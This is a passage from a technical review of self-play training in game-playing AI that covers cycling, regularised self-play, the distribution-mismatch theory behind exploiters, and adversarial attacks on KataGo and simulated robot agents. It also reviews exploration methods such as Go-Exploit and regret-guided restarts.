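This gives the network practice against old strategies, which should reduce forgetting. But the same 80:20 split may not stop cycling in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the past versions, sampled evenly, together play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Every option then averages 0 against them, so these games don't push the agent towards any option. The other 80% of games still push it towards whatever beats its latest strategy, and with small steps it goes round the same loop at 80% of the speed.

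DeepMind's AlphaStar team moved further from plain self-play for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives three reasons why the game is hard for self-play. Its vast number of strategies and counter-strategies beat one another in cycles, naive self-play cannot feasibly discover new ones, and any it does discover may fail against people.

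In a blog post quoted by the news site Inverse, the team also warned that forgetting can leave an agent "chasing its tail", and gave rock-paper-scissors as the example. They mentioned playing against a mixture of all previous strategies as one solution, but did not think it was enough to have every agent try to win. DeepMind (2019) explains that AlphaStar's training included separate agents whose job was to expose the main agent's flaws. The decision to train such opponents is evidence that the designers did not expect copies of the main agent to find those flaws.

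### A pull towards a reference strategy

Regularised self-play tackles cycling by changing what the agent optimises. The agent still tries to score well against its current opponent, but it pays a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write one such update, called magnetic mirror descent, as

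new strategy = the π that maximises E[*q*(*A*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

Here *A* is an action drawn from π, *q*(*A*) is its value against the current opponent, π_t is the agent's current strategy and ρ is the reference. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The middle term pulls the agent towards the reference with strength α, and the last term limits the size of each step. The pull applies afresh at every step, unlike the penalty in "follow the regularised leader", which loses influence because the total scores keep growing while the penalty does not.

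If the reference strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays each option a third of the time, the update amounts to the earlier multiplicative-weights step, followed by raising each probability to the power 1/(1 + αη) and rescaling, which makes the probabilities more equal. With η = 1 and α = 0.5, the strategy that starts by playing rock half the time still shifts towards paper and then scissors, but it spirals inward. Its exploitability falls from 0.25 to 0.08 after four steps and to less than 0.01 after 14, compared with 0.80 after 14 steps under the plain rule.

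At this step size, the strategy settles at the equilibrium only if the pull is strong enough (α greater than about 0.155). With a weaker pull, it keeps circling.

When the reference strategy is not itself an equilibrium, a strong pull toward it makes the agent settle on a compromise between the reference and an equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that one gradient method reaches such a compromise, called a regularised equilibrium, through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their guarantee applies to the best strategy found during training, which may not be the last. To get closer to a true equilibrium, researchers weaken the pull as training proceeds or let the reference move with the agent.

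#### Tests in games with known exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that self-play had a bad reputation partly because researchers used too little regularisation. They tested this on five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have 6 million to 27 million distinguishable situations, thousands of times as many as Leduc hold'em, but are still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

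The team compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's move probabilities directly towards better results. The team ran these in self-play with a bonus for randomness, which acts much like a pull towards the uniform strategy. Three others built on methods with convergence proofs, including fictitious play. None of these outperformed the general-purpose methods, and most did considerably worse.

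The randomness bonus worked best at settings between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in widely used libraries were between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who tried self-play with those defaults could therefore have blamed the whole approach for poor results caused by the bonus being too small.

The results do not show that regularised self-play reaches equilibrium in large games. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their code, they measured approximate exploitability of 0.14 and 0.20 (the maximum is 1) in two of the games after 10 million training steps. Four of the five games are also rather similar, and the team tested only one version of each rival approach. They had predicted that the rival approaches would do worse, and they published all their tuning results so that others could check whether the comparison was fair.

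Savcı compared several reference strategies directly with plain self-play in two small poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and a single round of betting. The exploitability figures are exact, and refer to the average strategy over training:

| Training method | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.373 | 0.741 |
| Pull towards a fixed strategy | 0.538 | 0.552 |
| Pull towards a snapshot of the agent, renewed at intervals | 0.301 | 0.227 |
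| Pull towards a running average of the agent's strategies (GARIP) | 0.076 | 0.074 |

The running average reduced exploitability by a factor of about five in Kuhn poker and ten in Leduc. A pull towards a fixed strategy increased exploitability in Kuhn poker, so regularisation does not always help. Savcı used default settings for each method and expects that tuning the snapshot method would close much of the gap to GARIP, so the comparison with plain self-play is more informative than the ranking of the moving references.

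A moving reference can also trail too far behind the agent and pull it back towards a strategy it has rightly abandoned. In a simple video game, GARIP never collapsed into an exploitable strategy at its default averaging rate, but it did in 75% of runs when the average moved eight times more slowly.

In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) used a moving average of the network's own parameters as the reference. They compared this with self-play that pulls towards the uniform strategy, with settings tuned for every method, but did not test plain self-play. In Kuhn poker, EMAgnet's exploitability was 0.013, against 0.026 and 0.022 for two versions of the uniform pull. These figures are not directly comparable with Savcı's, because Maidment and colleagues average exploitability over the two players and Savcı adds it up. In an uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, they found no significant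 difference between the methods.

The advantage was larger in games with many useless moves. In one, the player chooses rock, paper or scissors by walking to a particular square on a grid, and forfeits if time runs out first. A pull towards uniformly random steps makes the agent miss the squares. EMAgnet's moving average reached an exploitability of 0.18 in this game, while the two uniform versions stayed at 0.37 and 0.50. The same problem would arise in Go, where most legal moves in a typical position are bad.

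### How much of this applies to Go

The case for endless cycling is weaker in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. If White's bonus for moving second includes half a point, no game can end in a tie, and one side must have a plan that wins against every reply. An equilibrium strategy for that side must win every game, so it can choose randomly only among plans that always win.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also analysed games in which no equilibrium uses every action. In these games, the players' strategies converge to mixtures of the actions that appear in some equilibrium, and any further cycling stays within those mixtures. If each complete plan for Go counts as an action, the side with a winning plan ends up cycling among perfect plans, which does it no harm, and the other side loses to perfect play whatever it does.

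This argument applies to a learner that tracks a separate probability for every plan and updates all of them exactly. A real program does neither, so it could cycle among flawed strategies for a long time before any such convergence occurred.

Savcı's experiments with board games give some idea of whether this happens. All four games have perfect information, so none requires randomisation. After self-play, Savcı trained an exploiter against each agent:

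| Game | Exploiter's win rate after plain self-play | After self-play with GARIP |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi, on a 3 by 4 board | 25% | 43% |
| Hex, on an 11 by 11 board | 93% | 92% |

GARIP adds a reference and also changes the training opponent, but the snapshot method, which keeps the current opponent, gave similar improvements in Connect Four (44%) and Othello (67%). A pull towards past strategies can therefore help even when the best strategy need not be random. It hurt performance in Animal Shogi, where the plain agent became steadily harder to exploit during training and also beat the regularised agents head to head.

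Savcı attributes the difference to cycling, which he infers in Connect Four and Othello because the plain agent's exploitability hardly fell during training. That evidence is thin, since exploitability was just as flat in Hex, which he explains by saying the game was too hard for the agents to learn. Slow learning or poor coverage could produce the same flat curve in Connect Four and Othello. The agents also trained far less than KataGo and played without tree search, and Savcı names AlphaZero-style agents as a next step.

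Overfitting to the training opponent does not depend on randomisation, so it carries over to Go more readily. The loss on the smallest laser-tag map shows that it does not need much hidden information either, although players there move simultaneously, unlike in Go.

Comparing the networks that developers save during training should reveal cycling and forgetting. If KataGo could once defend its loops but forgot how, some earlier version should defend them better than later ones do. But loops are so rare in ordinary self-play that KataGo may never have learned to defend them. In that case, training it to stay close to its past strategies would preserve the gap.

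Regularised self-play works less well when agents rarely reach the positions that matter. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) studied games in which a player must carry out a long, exact sequence of moves to make each strategic choice. Even with a moving reference, agents were less exploitable after the same amount of computing when some training games began from later positions.

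## Positions that self-play games never reach

In self-play, both players use the same network, so they tend to avoid the same lines of play. An exploiter has no reason to avoid them and can lead the agent into positions it has hardly ever trained on. Several known weaknesses of self-play agents occur in such positions, although lack of experience does not fully explain them.

### Two distributions over positions

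Let *d*(*s*) be the fraction of positions in self-play games that are *s*, and *x*(*s*) the same fraction in games between the agent and an exploiter. The agent plays one side in both kinds of game, so any difference between *d* and *x* comes from the opponent's moves.

The difference grows quickly with each unusual move, because the probability of an exact sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The agent's own moves have the same probabilities in both kinds of game. If the exploiter always plays a move that the agent would choose 5% of the time, the sequence becomes 20 times as likely as in self-play. Five such moves make it 3.2 million times as likely, and ten make it about 10 trillion times as likely. Even if every other move were certain, the sequence with five unusual moves would occur only about 18 times in KataGo's 57 million self-play games, and the one with ten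 would almost certainly never occur. However, many sequences lead to similar positions, so a type of position can be much more common than any single sequence that leads to it.

### How an exploiter magnifies a rare error

Let *e*(*s*) be the size of the agent's error in position *s*, which is never negative. Its average error against the exploiter is

Σ *x*(*s*) *e*(*s*) = Σ [*x*(*s*) / *d*(*s*)] · *d*(*s*) *e*(*s*) ≤ *C* · Σ *d*(*s*) *e*(*s*)

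where *C* is the largest value of *x*(*s*)/*d*(*s*) for any position. The error against the exploiter is therefore at most *C* times the error in self-play. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a ratio of this kind, the "distribution mismatch coefficient", to measure how hard it is for a learner to explore. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the ratio is finite only if the training distribution includes every state that the other distribution does. If the exploiter can reach even one position that is missing from training, the bound guarantees nothing. Training equally on all positions would keep *C* below the number of positions, but Go has far too many positions for that to help.

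For example, suppose we check one decisive position from each game and count an error of 1 if the agent misjudges it and 0 if it does not. If 0.1% of these positions in self-play belong to a class that the agent always misjudges, the class adds only 0.001 to the average error in self-play. If an exploiter reaches that class in 97% of its games, the class adds 0.97 to the average error against the exploiter, which is 970 times as much.

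Now suppose the agent also misjudges 5% of all other decisive positions. The developers could improve it in two ways:

| Change to the agent | Average error in self-play | Average error against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| Halve the error rate on ordinary positions | 0.026 | 0.971 |
| Cut the error rate on the rare class to 5% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Training that minimises the average error in self-play has far more to gain from the change that leaves the agent exploitable.

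### What the data would have to cover

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out which recorded games a learner needs to find an equilibrium. With only one decision-maker, records that cover optimal play can be enough. In a two-player zero-sum game, the records must cover games in which one player follows the equilibrium strategy and the other does anything at all, not just games in which both follow it.

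Their proof uses a small game. Player 1 chooses A or B and wants a high payoff, while player 2 chooses X or Y and wants a low one. The records cover three of the four combinations:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | no data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is A and X if the missing payoff is 0, and B and Y if it is 1. The records include the equilibrium pair in both cases, but the learner cannot work out which case it is in, however much more data it gets on the same three combinations. Whatever strategies it chooses, the two players' exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

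The same result holds when players take turns. When the data do cover the necessary games, the amount of data Cui and Du's algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest ratio between the distributions.

A self-play agent generates new games as it learns, rather than training on a fixed set of records. But both sides in those games follow the current strategy, whereas the theorem requires games where one side tries every option. The proof also treats each situation separately, so it does not show whether a neural network could make up for the missing games by generalising from those it has played.

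An experiment in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* suggests that an agent can play perfectly from the starting position and still make mistakes in other positions. In the game of Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with all the squares below and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses. The researchers added a loss term to AlphaZero-style training that favoured the moves of a perfect solver. On a 10 by 11 board, the agent played 60 games from the normal starting position and made no mistakes in the 793 moves that the solver could grade. In a small sample of positions reached by random moves, it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 cases. The researchers suggest that it may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches.

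### Why the missing data do not arrive

According to Plaat, self-play covers positions by playing a very large number of games and using tree search to explore new ones. The difficulty is that the network's own outputs guide this exploration.

Suppose White has a winning attack, but the value head rates it at −0.9 and the policy head gives it a probability of 0.001. White's other moves average 0. Under the search formula with α = 1, the attack's total after one visit is

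−0.9 + 0.001 × √(*N* − 1) / 2

This stays below 0 until *N* reaches about 3.2 million, so a search of 800 visits visits the attack at most once. White plays something else, and the policy head again learns to give the attack a probability of about 0.001. Since White doesn't play the attack, no game result corrects the value head. Random noise in training, which makes the agent try some unlikely moves, weakens this loop but does not remove it.

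Self-play usually corrects an agent that overrates a move, because the agent plays the move and loses. But when the network overrates Black's whole position, it also underrates White's attack, so when it plays White it doesn't make the attack that would expose Black's mistake.

Even when the position occurs, its result can be misleading. In Connect Four, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* reports 814 self-play positions that a perfect solver classified as lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them (14%) because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Each such game trains the value head to evaluate a lost position as a win.

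Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search to bring more misjudged positions into self-play chess. After a small number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the proportions in which it explores the opponent's replies. From then on, it models the opponent as choosing replies in those proportions, even if some turn out badly. The search therefore favors moves that lead to positions a shallow search would misjudge. With 1,000 visits per move and a freeze after five visits, about half the games were draws, compared with most games under ordinary search.

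Joshi estimates from a quick scan of the games that "interesting" positions were 20 to 30 times as frequent as with ordinary search. He predicts that training on such games could make agents less vulnerable to exploiters. The increase supports the idea that ordinary search steers self-play away from positions the network misjudges.

Researchers can train exploiters to seek out positions that the victim rarely reaches. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) proposes giving the exploiter extra rewards for visiting new states and for pulling the victim away from its usual paths.

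### The pass attack on KataGo

The first exploiter Wang and colleagues trained took advantage of a mistake at the very end of the game. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

The exploiter secures a corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes without capturing those stones, even though they stop most of its territory from scoring. The exploiter passes too and wins on the points from its corner.

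In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

Premature passing caused KataGo's losses. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the exploiter lost all 1,600 test games. Some people suspected that KataGo was following human scoring customs, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for playing under human conventions, and its training had included the rules they used.

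Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's estimates were so wrong because these games look very different from its self-play games. The accuracy of the exploiter's own network supports this. That network, which had trained on such games, estimated the exploiter's chance of winning at 98.6%, very close to the actual rate of 98.8%. A much smaller network than KataGo's can therefore judge these positions correctly after seeing enough of them.

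Simple scripted opponents also won games against KataGo. One that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to this opponent and to one that played random moves anywhere on the board. None of these scripts worked well once KataGo used at least four visits per move, and the trained exploiter failed at 32 visits. Even a short search can find the consequences of a bad pass, because they are only a move away.

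### The gift attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had a small share of its self-play games begin from positions containing loops, to protect it against the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new exploiters against a version from December 2023. One exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. Trained with 6% of the compute used to train that version, it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move, where KataGo is normally superhuman.

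The exploiter arranges its stones so that KataGo lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here the superko rule, which forbids repeating a board position, prevents this. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so it has the information it needs. David Wu, KataGo's creator, found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Shapes like the one in the attack are reasonably common, but in ordinary games the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from these harmless cases.

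This explains why KataGo misses the danger, but not why it offers the stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that offering them would not benefit KataGo even without superko, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo's behaviour as inexplicable. Training may do little to discourage a move that is normally harmless.

The board here can look ordinary, unlike the boards in games won by the pass attack. The shape is familiar, but it rarely occurs with a history that makes the recapture illegal, so counting how often the shape occurs would miss this blind spot.

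### Simulated robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether unfamiliar observations can defeat a self-play agent. The agents under attack controlled simulated robots in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Both sides had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponent. Each exploiter trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long.

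The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the exploiter stopped it in 86%. The exploiter collapsed into a contorted position on the ground and never stood up, and the runner often fell over without the two robots touching.

#### The masking test

The exploiter might have won because it got in the runner's way or because the sight of it disrupted the runner's network. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The exploiter could still block or trip the runner, but the runner could no longer see the exploiter's movements.

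| Opponent | Opponent's wins against the normal runner | Opponent's wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | at most 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, but the masked runner won 99% of its games against the exploiter. The exploiter's success therefore depended on what the runner observed.

#### The activation test

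Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victim's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, as it played different opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to estimate how probable the activations in other games were. Activations were least probable against the exploiter. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as probable as in new games against the original opponent, except in humanoid sumo.

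Further training gave similar evidence, since experience with the strange observations seems to have removed most of their effect. When the researchers trained the runner against the exploiter, the exploiter's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A new exploiter could still beat the retrained runner, but it did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

#### Unfamiliar opponents that did no harm

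Strange behavior alone was usually not enough to beat the victims. Gleave and colleagues tried one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. In the activation test, the victims' activations were only slightly more probable against the random opponent than against the exploiter. Yet both simple opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and in You Shall Not Pass. They did better only in the penalty shootout, where they won 30% to 50% of games against some victims.

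Most victims could therefore cope with strange observations that were not chosen to harm them. Through training, the exploiter had found the unfamiliar situations in which the victim responded badly. In the distribution bound, even a very large *C* does no harm if the agent's errors are small in the positions the exploiter reaches.

A victim may also be easier to exploit when its opponent can look unfamiliar in more ways. In sumo, an exploiter did much worse with four-legged robots, where the victim received 15 numbers describing its opponent's position, than with humanoids, where it received 24. The two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over, so this comparison is only suggestive.

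### How often large loops occur in self-play

The cyclic attack requires a large loop of stones that is not safe for another reason. Wu estimates that such loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. He bases this partly on professional Go, where a notable case appears only once every few years and usually makes the news. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common and cause no difficulty.

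If the estimate is right, the exploiter's win rate of 97.3% implies that it reaches large loops at least 970 times as often as self-play does, which is about the ratio in the worked example. But 0.1% of 57 million games is still 57,000 games, so KataGo may have encountered thousands of large loops in training without learning to judge them.

KataGo's later training provides some indirect evidence that loops were rare in self-play. After a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from positions that already contained loops, Wu saw many of the network's predictions change dramatically within two months, and they were still improving. He infers that loops must previously have been much rarer than that. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people selected the new starting positions to expose the problem, and the network probably learns more from a game that starts from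 one of them than from a game in which a loop happens to form.

### Why rarity is not a complete explanation

Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is new to KataGo's network, yet KataGo usually plays such positions extremely well. Explaining the cyclic attack therefore requires showing how what the network learned about ordinary groups carries over to most new positions, and why it fails to carry over to large loops.

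Wu tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the loop but kept the other tactical features, including the surrounded group inside it, the error consistently went away. The edited positions were about as unfamiliar as the originals, since they still came from games that no strong player would play. So the problem is specific to loops, and Wu suspects that the network miscounts their liberties.

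Rarity can explain why such an error persists. A rule that works for ordinary groups but fails for loops barely hurts the agent's results in self-play, so training does little to correct it. Rarity cannot explain why the network learned that rule, or how many examples it would need to learn a better one. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack even after training on many positions with loops.

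## Random exploration and varied starting positions within self-play

AlphaZero-style training adds randomness so that the agent does not keep repeating the same few games. The randomness can uncover a single good move that the network underrates, but it is very unlikely to uncover a long plan of such moves. Starting some games from other positions works better, as long as the right positions are among them.

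### Moves sampled early in the game

In the first part of each training game, AlphaZero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the number of visits the move received in the search. After that, it plays the most visited move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a chess version that sampled the first 30 moves, counting both players' moves.

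Sampling moves throughout the game would harm training, because the agent would keep playing weaker moves and learning from the resulting games. But stopping early leaves later positions less varied. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) counted the distinct positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth in Connect Four. The count's trend changed abruptly at move 10, where sampling stopped.

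KataGo samples its moves throughout the game, but steadily less randomly. It raises each move's share of the visits to the power 1/*T*, where *T* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. When *T* is 0.2, a move with a tenth as many visits as the most-visited move is 100,000 times less likely to be chosen. In the cyclic attack described earlier, White began to surround the loop only at move 74, when *T* would have been close to its minimum.

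### Noise at the root of the search

AlphaZero also adds noise to the policy before each search. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's version:

*P* = 0.75 *p* + 0.25 η

Here *p* is the policy head's probability for a move and η is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. KataGo's settings make the shares very uneven. With 250 legal moves, about two typically get more than a tenth of the noise each, while more than 200 get less than a thousandth each. Every search therefore substantially boosts a few randomly chosen moves.

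The noise applies only at the root, the current position in the game. Further down the tree, the search uses the policy head's unmodified probabilities.

Suppose an exploiter's plan requires five specific moves, and the policy head gives each of them a probability close to zero. Each move gets 1/250 of the noise on average, which adds 0.25/250, or 0.001, to its probability. If the agent drew its moves directly from *P*, it would play all five in a row with a probability of about 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵.

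Across the roughly 10¹⁰ positions in KataGo's self-play games, noise would be expected to produce a specified five-move sequence about 0.00001 times, or about 0.001 times if the moves could come in any order. It would produce a single specified move about 10 million times. Noise is therefore a reasonable way to test isolated surprising moves, but it has almost no chance of finding plans in which the network rates every move as bad.

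#### How the search discards noisy moves

The true chance is lower still, because the agent plays moves in proportion to their visits and the search soon stops visiting most moves boosted by noise. The value head rates the winning attack from the previous section at −0.9, while the alternatives average 0. In a search of 800 visits, the attack gets a second visit only if *P* is at least 0.064. With KataGo's settings, noise raises *P* that high in roughly one search in 1,600.

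A second visit may not help much either, because the attack's later moves get no noise and the search continues with moves to which the policy head already assigns high probability. If the plan's second and third moves also look bad, the search will probably keep rating the first one badly.

Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move could get a poor first evaluation and then receive no further visits. KataGo therefore gives every move the search has tried at least √(2 × *P* × total visits) visits. For a move with *P* = 0.025 in a search of 800 visits, that is about six. Most moves tried because of noise are bad, so KataGo then removes the extra visits from the policy head's training target unless the search found the move to be good. The extra visits make a single surprising move more likely to be recognized as good, but the same network still guides all six visits.

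### KataGo's additional sources of variety

Wu's training run also varied the rules, the board size and the bonus for moving second. On the full board, KataGo sampled about the first 14 moves of a game from the policy head, without search. In 5% of games, Black received extra moves at the start.

At 2.5% of positions, KataGo branched to an alternative move and ran a full search on the resulting position to create a training example. It usually drew the alternative from the policy head, but in 5% of branches it chose uniformly among all legal moves. A quarter of the branches continued for a second move, a quarter of those for a third, and so on, so only one in 256 reached five moves.

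In another 5% of games, KataGo picked between three and ten random moves early on, evaluated each with the network and played the one it rated highest. This produces strange openings, but when the value head underrates a strong move, KataGo will usually play one of the other random moves instead.

KataGo also varied its search effort, running a full search of 600 and later 1,000 visits on a random quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 to 200 visits on the rest. This was mainly to finish more games, since each game gives the value head only one result to learn from. KataGo switched off the noise in fast searches, so all five moves of the hypothetical plan would also have to fall on full-search turns, which happens about once in 1,000 times.

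Wu added most of this variety so that KataGo could analyse amateur games, which contain handicaps and mistakes that strong self-play would not produce. He thought its effect on overall strength was very likely limited. The variety did not protect KataGo from the pass attack or the cyclic attack. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post from the trading firm where Wu worked, had already described blind spots for specific unusual shapes as a known weakness of Go programs. Its example is Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a problem that earlier programs, including KataGo, almost completely failed to analyse correctly.

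### Restarting from the agent's own positions

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, begins most training games from positions the agent has already encountered. Despite its name, it does not train an exploiter. It works as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, start a game from the normal opening position. Otherwise, pick a starting position uniformly at random from an archive.
2. Play the game as AlphaZero would, sampling the first few moves after the new starting point.
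3. Add the positions from this game to the archive.

In another version, the archive holds positions that appeared in the search tree, including ones that the agent never played.

The team trained 30 agents with each version. After training, the four versions won between 64% and 67% of their games against ordinary AlphaZero in 9 by 9 Go, and between 59% and 64% in Connect Four. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit also learned faster than AlphaZero with KataGo's openings and branches, which improved only slightly on ordinary AlphaZero.

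Some of Go-Exploit's gain may come from finishing more games rather than from variety. Games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many for the same number of positions, which gave its value head about twice as many independent results to learn from. The value head predicted results more accurately even in games from the normal start, where its mean squared error in 9 by 9 Go fell from 0.293 to between 0.214 and 0.241.

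#### Choosing the positions the agent misjudged

Uniform sampling spends many games on positions the agent already plays well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, instead restart from positions where the agent's evaluation turned out to be badly wrong. They measure this with

*R*(*s*_t) = [1 / (*T* − *t*)] Σ (*V*_i − *z*)²

where *z* is the result of the game, *T* is its final move, *V*_i is the search's value for the move it chose at position *i*, and the sum runs from position *t* to the end. This is the squared error from AlphaZero's training loss, applied to the search's values and averaged over the rest of the game. It is unrelated to the regret in the no-regret theorem.

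After each game, an additional output of the network scores every position in the game and in its search trees. The program takes the position with the highest score and calculates its regret, or estimates it if the position occurred only in the search. A buffer keeps the 100 positions with the highest regret. Half of all games start from a position in the buffer, chosen with probability proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice the regret of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. After each restart, the program averages the position's old regret with the new one, and the position gradually drops out of the buffer as the agent learns to handle it.

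Predicting regret directly is difficult because it is close to zero for most positions, and because high values fall once the agent trains on them. The scoring output therefore only has to rank positions. The program converts the scores into probabilities ρ that add up to 1, and training reduces the loss

−log Σ ρ(*s*) *e*^*R*(*s*)

which is lowest when the highest-regret position in the set gets nearly all the probability.

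After training from scratch, the method had these advantages in Elo points:

| Game | Over AlphaZero | Over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 by 9 | 76 | 96 |
| Othello, 10 by 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

A lead of 77 points corresponds to scoring about 61%. Judging from the figures, Go-Exploit also finished behind AlphaZero in Go and Hex, despite leading early in training. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn something from most positions at first, but that later in training a randomly chosen position is rarely useful.

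In the same study, a strong 9 by 9 Go agent started with a 69.3% win rate against a KataGo network of the same size. Further training with regret-guided restarts raised this to 78.2%. Further training with ordinary AlphaZero resulted in 70.2%, and with Go-Exploit 69.2%, neither of which is a meaningful change.

#### Errors that leave no regret

Both teams measured playing strength and learning speed. Neither trained an exploiter against the finished agents, so the gains do not show that the agents became less exploitable.

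Regret-guided restarts should help with errors that self-play exposes occasionally, because a position where a game happens to reveal a mistake can become the starting point for many more games. However, the method works only when a game's result contradicts the agent's evaluation. When both sides share an error, this seldom happens, so the error's regret stays close to zero.

KataGo's confident losses to the pass attack would give a regret of nearly 4, the maximum. But such a game happens only if the opponent steers towards this ending, and KataGo did not do that when it played itself.

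### Starting positions from outside self-play

Starting positions can also come from other players' games. Lanier and colleagues tested data-augmented game starts, which use recorded games between players who have mastered the mechanics of a game but may have poor strategy. Each training game starts from a random recorded position with probability β, and from the normal start otherwise. Both sides then continue by self-play, so the agent does not have to imitate the recorded moves.

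Lanier and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. As in the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, players made each choice by walking to a square, with just enough steps to reach it. The recordings came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked correctly but chose its strategy at random. The team could calculate exploitability exactly because the walking can be reduced to the probability of making each choice.

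Without the walking, augmented starting positions made little difference in either game. When each choice in Goofspiel required ten steps, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while agents with augmented starts became substantially less exploitable. With 20 steps, ordinary self-play stayed at about 6 and learned nothing useful, but the augmented agents continued to improve. This is direct evidence that augmented starts can reduce exploitability, though the scripted player could already reach every choice that mattered.

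#### A complication when players hide information

Changing the starting positions can also change the equilibrium. Suppose player 2 must act without seeing what player 1 chose. Player 2 should use player 1's strategy to work out how likely each choice is. But if every training game starts just after that choice, with each option equally common, player 2 learns to respond to an opponent who chooses uniformly at random.

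Lanier and colleagues built a game to demonstrate this. With recorded starts only (β = 1), exploitability settled above 0.7, even without any walking. To fix this, they used both kinds of start (β = 0.5) and added an input that marks which kind each game had. After training, they set the input to "normal start", and the bias largely disappeared. The problem does not arise in Go or chess, where both players see the whole position.

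### Brick Tic-Tac-Toe

Small experiments show how far an agent can generalise from the starting positions it gets. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) introduced a game of the same name, in which players try to get four in a row on a 7 by 7 board with one blocked square, the brick. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is.

Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero agent with the brick always in the centre. Moving first against a strong conventional search program, the agent won all 100 games with the brick there, even without search. It lost all 100 when the brick was one square diagonally from the centre, and increasing its search from 100 to 1,000 visits per move did not help. Another agent, trained with two brick positions, won all 100 games with the brick in that off-centre square, although it had not trained on that position.

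They then tested agents on all 49 brick positions, with ten games on each:

| Brick positions in training | Wins with 100 visits per move | Wins with 1,000 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

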